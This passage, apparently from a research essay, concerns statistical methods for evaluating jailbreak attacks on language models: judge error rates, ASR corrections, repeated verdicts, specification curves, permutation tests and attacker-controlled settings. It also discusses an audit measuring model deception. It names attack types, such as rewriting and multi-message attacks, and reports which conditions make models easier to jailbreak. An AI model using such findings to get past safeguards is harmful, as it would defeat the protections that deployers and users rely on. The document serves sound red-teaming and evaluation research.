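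Other judges err in the opposite direction. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four of them on 596 responses that people had already labelled. He reports each judge's precision (the share of flagged responses that are harmful) and its recall, or TPR. These figures also determine the ASR each judge would have given. The correct ASR, according to the human labels, was about 45%.

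| Judge | Precision | Recall | ASR on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The last three are small general-purpose models. Gao gave them short instructions and notes that different wording might have raised their recall. Stronger judges miss less, but they still miss a lot. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 5% and missed 23% when checked against human labels, close to the errors of FAR.AI's judge.

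Gao recommends multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier, this gives 44%, very near the true rate. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers an estimate that was already far too low. Gao acknowledges that the correction doesn't account for harm the judge misses.

Even for the classifier, the correction works only if the attack succeeds about as often as the attacks in the labelled sample. The classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses. If an attack really succeeded 5% of the time, the measured rate would be about 20%, and multiplying by 0.835 would only reduce it to 17%. The formula with TPR and FPR would recover the 5%, provided those two rates stayed the same.

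Jailbreak evaluators can check their specifications against human labels, whereas social scientists have no correct answer to compare theirs with. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six judging methods on two human-labelled datasets. JADES agreed best with people overall, and the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT also did well. An evaluator can therefore drop the poor judges and correct the others before drawing a curve, so that the remaining spread better reflects real uncertainty.

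Labels can't settle what should count as harm, however. If one judge counts any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful and another requires working instructions, they are measuring different things. Each definition needs its own curve, because a curve that mixed them would have the same fault as a set of specifications with different estimands.

### Requiring the same result ten times

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same result. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four attacks on five open-weight models and asked the judge for up to ten verdicts on each result. When an attack had to get a harmful verdict ten times out of ten, the ASR fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations of attack, model and judge that they compared. The rewriting attack from the May proposal fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same.

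The authors introduce this as a sign that jailbreaks don't work consistently, but their results suggest that the inconsistency comes from the judge. With the judge's temperature at 0, requiring ten harmful verdicts made no difference to the ASR. With it at 1, an attack that spreads the request over several messages had an ASR of 32% under the ten-verdict rule, compared with 86% at temperature 0.

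Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a single verdict overstates attack success, but they would need human labels to show this. If a judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10), so requiring all ten verdicts to agree would usually reject a real success. This stricter rule reduces false alarms but increases misses. Averaging the ten verdicts would reduce the randomness without pushing the result in either direction. Setting the temperature to 0 also removes most of the randomness, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently wrong.

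The target model's responses also vary, depending on the random seed and temperature. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 14.3% of requests fell below the study's stability threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of flips between refusing and complying rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

Evaluators can count these repeated responses in different ways. If an attack works half the time on a request, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 99.9%, and the chance of ten successes is 0.1%. An attacker who can recognise a good answer needs only one success, but one who can't check the answers, or who wants a prompt to pass on to others, needs an attack that works reliably. The number of successes to require depends on the threat model, so an evaluator shouldn't treat one and ten as interchangeable options on the same curve.

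### A curve for a deception audit

At least one audit method already uses a specification curve for the evaluator's choices. In the Microsoft paper *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) describe software that turns a written list of measurement choices into an audit and runs it. They tried it on deception in conversation. A language model played the user in 120 scenarios, and a judge decided whether the tested model complied with a set of honesty rules. The rates measure compliance, so higher is better.

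Under the standard choices, GPT-5.5 complied in 82% of conversations. Repeating the conversations with the same choices gave rates between 82% and 87%, which shows how much the rate varies by chance. Using a different model as the simulated user raised the rate above 90%, as did telling the judge to flag only clear and direct evidence. The curve plots the rates for combinations of these choices, and a strip below it shows which choices produced each rate.

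The judge had the largest effect. Fogliato and colleagues had three models judge the same conversations from three tested models.

| Judge | Compliance of GPT-5.5 | Compliance of Opus 4.7 | Compliance of Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge and last when Grok 4.3 is. Opus 4.7 also ranks itself first, but Grok 4.3 doesn't, so self-favouritism can't explain the whole pattern. Judges can also produce similar totals while disagreeing about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same rate, but they agreed on only ten of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

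Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between two models as decisive if it is smaller than the shift that reasonable measurement choices produce. They keep the definition of deception fixed so that all the rates on the curve measure the same thing. They compare each shift with the variation between reruns but don't run a joint test of the whole curve.

Their audit does not include an attacker who searches for the most effective variant. FAR.AI's tests do search for variants, but Timm and colleagues vary their cost assumptions one at a time, keeping the others at their defaults. This would miss any effect that appears only when two assumptions change together.

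### Adding an attacker to the curve

The two approaches can be combined by treating the two kinds of choice differently. The evaluator's choices go on the curve, and each point shows the result for an attacker who picks the best available variant. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the threat model, including the definition of harm, the variants or search methods available to the attacker, and the budget.
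2. List the reasonable measurement choices. Check each judge against human labels, and correct or drop those that do badly.
3. Split each request set in two. For each combination of measurement choices, let the attacker find the best variant on one half, then score that variant on the other half.
4. Plot these scores from lowest to highest.
5. Below each score, mark the judge, request set and other choices that produced it.

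The second step gives the evaluator room to pick a convenient list. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis in computational social science, recommends choosing a small set of important combinations and preregistering it, because the choice of which ones are important can itself affect the result. It also recommends reporting the combinations that fail to run. In a jailbreak test, these would include combinations in which the judge refuses to classify a response or answers in an unusable format, which happened in 4.6% of Zhang's judgements.

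Here is an invented example with two judges, two request sets and three variants. Each set has 100 requests, 50 for choosing the variant and 50 for scoring it. One set covers a broad range of harms, and the other contains only technical requests.

| Judge | Request set | Variant 1, choosing half | Variant 2, choosing half | Variant 3, choosing half | Variant chosen | ASR, scoring half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
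| Strict | Technical | 22% | 34% | 2% | 2 | 32% |
| Strict | Broad | 30% | 40% | 4% | 2 | 36% |
| Lenient | Technical | 50% | 54% | 6% | 2 | 50% |
| Lenient | Broad | 62% | 48% | 8% | 1 | 58% |

The last column is the curve, which runs from 32% to 58%. Switching from the strict judge to the lenient one raises the result by 18 points on the technical requests and 22 on the broad ones. Switching from technical to broad requests raises it by only 4 points with the strict judge and 8 with the lenient one. The evaluator would therefore learn most from checking the judges.

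The average of all twelve results in the three middle columns is 30%, lower than every point on the curve. It mixes the evaluator's uncertainty about how to measure success with weak variants that the attacker would not use. An author who wanted a high number could report the 62% from the choosing half, and a developer who wanted a low one could report 32%. The full curve would show readers where both numbers came from.

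The change of winner in the last row suggests that at least one judge's error rates differ between variants. If each judge had the same error rates for every variant, switching judges would raise or lower all the results but keep the variants in the same order, apart from chance. On the broad requests, variant 1 scores higher than variant 2 under the lenient judge but well below it under the strict one. Variant 1 may produce answers that look harmful but aren't, or the strict judge may miss its real successes.

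Scoring the winning variant on new requests corrects for the chance that it won by luck, but not for a judge that always overrates its responses. Human raters should therefore label a sample of responses from each winning variant. The evaluator could also choose the variant with one judge and score it with another, though this helps only if the second judge doesn't overrate the same responses.

Extra judges and thresholds are fairly cheap to add because the evaluator can apply them to stored responses. New request sets and sampling settings require new runs of the attack, which can be expensive if the attacker adapts to the target. An evaluator with a small budget could start with several judges and one request set.

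### Comparing two models by swapping their labels

Specification curves for two models may not show whether one is more vulnerable than the other. Evaluators can adapt the hurricane study's permutation test to check this, provided that both models received the same requests and variants.

For each request, the computer tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, swaps the two models' results for every variant, try and judge. It then recomputes both curves from the beginning, including the choice of the best variant, and records the median difference between them. After several thousand rounds, the p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference was at least as large, in either direction, as the one in the actual data.

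With one variant and one judge, the test reduces to counting. In another invented example, suppose an attack succeeds only on the first model for 14 requests and only on the second for 4. Requests with the same result on both models don't matter, because swapping those results changes nothing. In 18 fair coin tosses, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 is about 3%, so p is about .03.

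The full test is useful because the points on a curve are not independent. Two judges may have scored the same responses, and two request sets may overlap. Swapping all the results for a request together preserves this dependence. If several requests are near-copies, their labels should be swapped together too.

The test assumes that if the two models did not differ, they would be interchangeable on every request, which is a stricter condition than having equal worst-case ASRs. Suppose one model is weak against variant 1 and the other is equally weak against variant 2. Their worst cases are the same, but the models are not interchangeable, and swapping their results would create artificial models that are partly weak against both variants. The p-value is then only approximate. It would be sensible to add an interval for the difference, computed by resampling the requests and recomputing both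 curves each time.

The test also cannot detect a judge that treats the models differently. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally vulnerable models scored 46% and 60%. With enough requests, the test would find a significant difference between the scores. That difference would be real, but only human labels for both models could show that it came from the judge.

### Choices that can belong to either side

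Threat models differ in which settings the attacker controls. Chouldechova and colleagues count changes to the system prompt or the decoding settings as possible parts of an attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, the attacker controls only the prompt.

| Setting | Outside the attacker's control | Under the attacker's control |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | The provider of a chatbot fixes it | The attacker runs the model or uses an interface that lets customers set it |
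| System prompt | The company that deploys the model writes it | The attacker is the one deploying the model |
| Number of tries | The question is how often a single message gets a harmful answer | The attacker can try again until the budget runs out |
| Amount of reasoning before the answer | The product sets it automatically | The customer can choose a level |

If the attacker controls a setting, it should be part of the search for the best variant. If the provider fixes it, the evaluator should use the provider's value. A setting belongs on the curve only when the evaluator doesn't know the provider's value, or when no value is clearly right.

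Confusing the attacker's choices with the evaluator's can change the conclusion. Beyer and colleagues measured an ASR of 77% on Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's system prompt and 47% without it. Anyone can download this model and choose the system prompt, so the relevant result for that attacker is 77%. On a specification curve, the two results would look like reasonable measurements that disagree. For a company that deploys the model with its own system prompt, perhaps neither number applies.

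The same question applies to the reasoning level in FAR.AI's tests. Timm and colleagues explain that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason more. They ran Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest level available, but first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level and planned to retest any promising variant at a high one. They call the high setting conservative because it tests a model near its most robust. But an attacker who can choose the level would pick whichever makes the attack easiest. The finding of no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore doesn't cover attackers who can select a level below medium.
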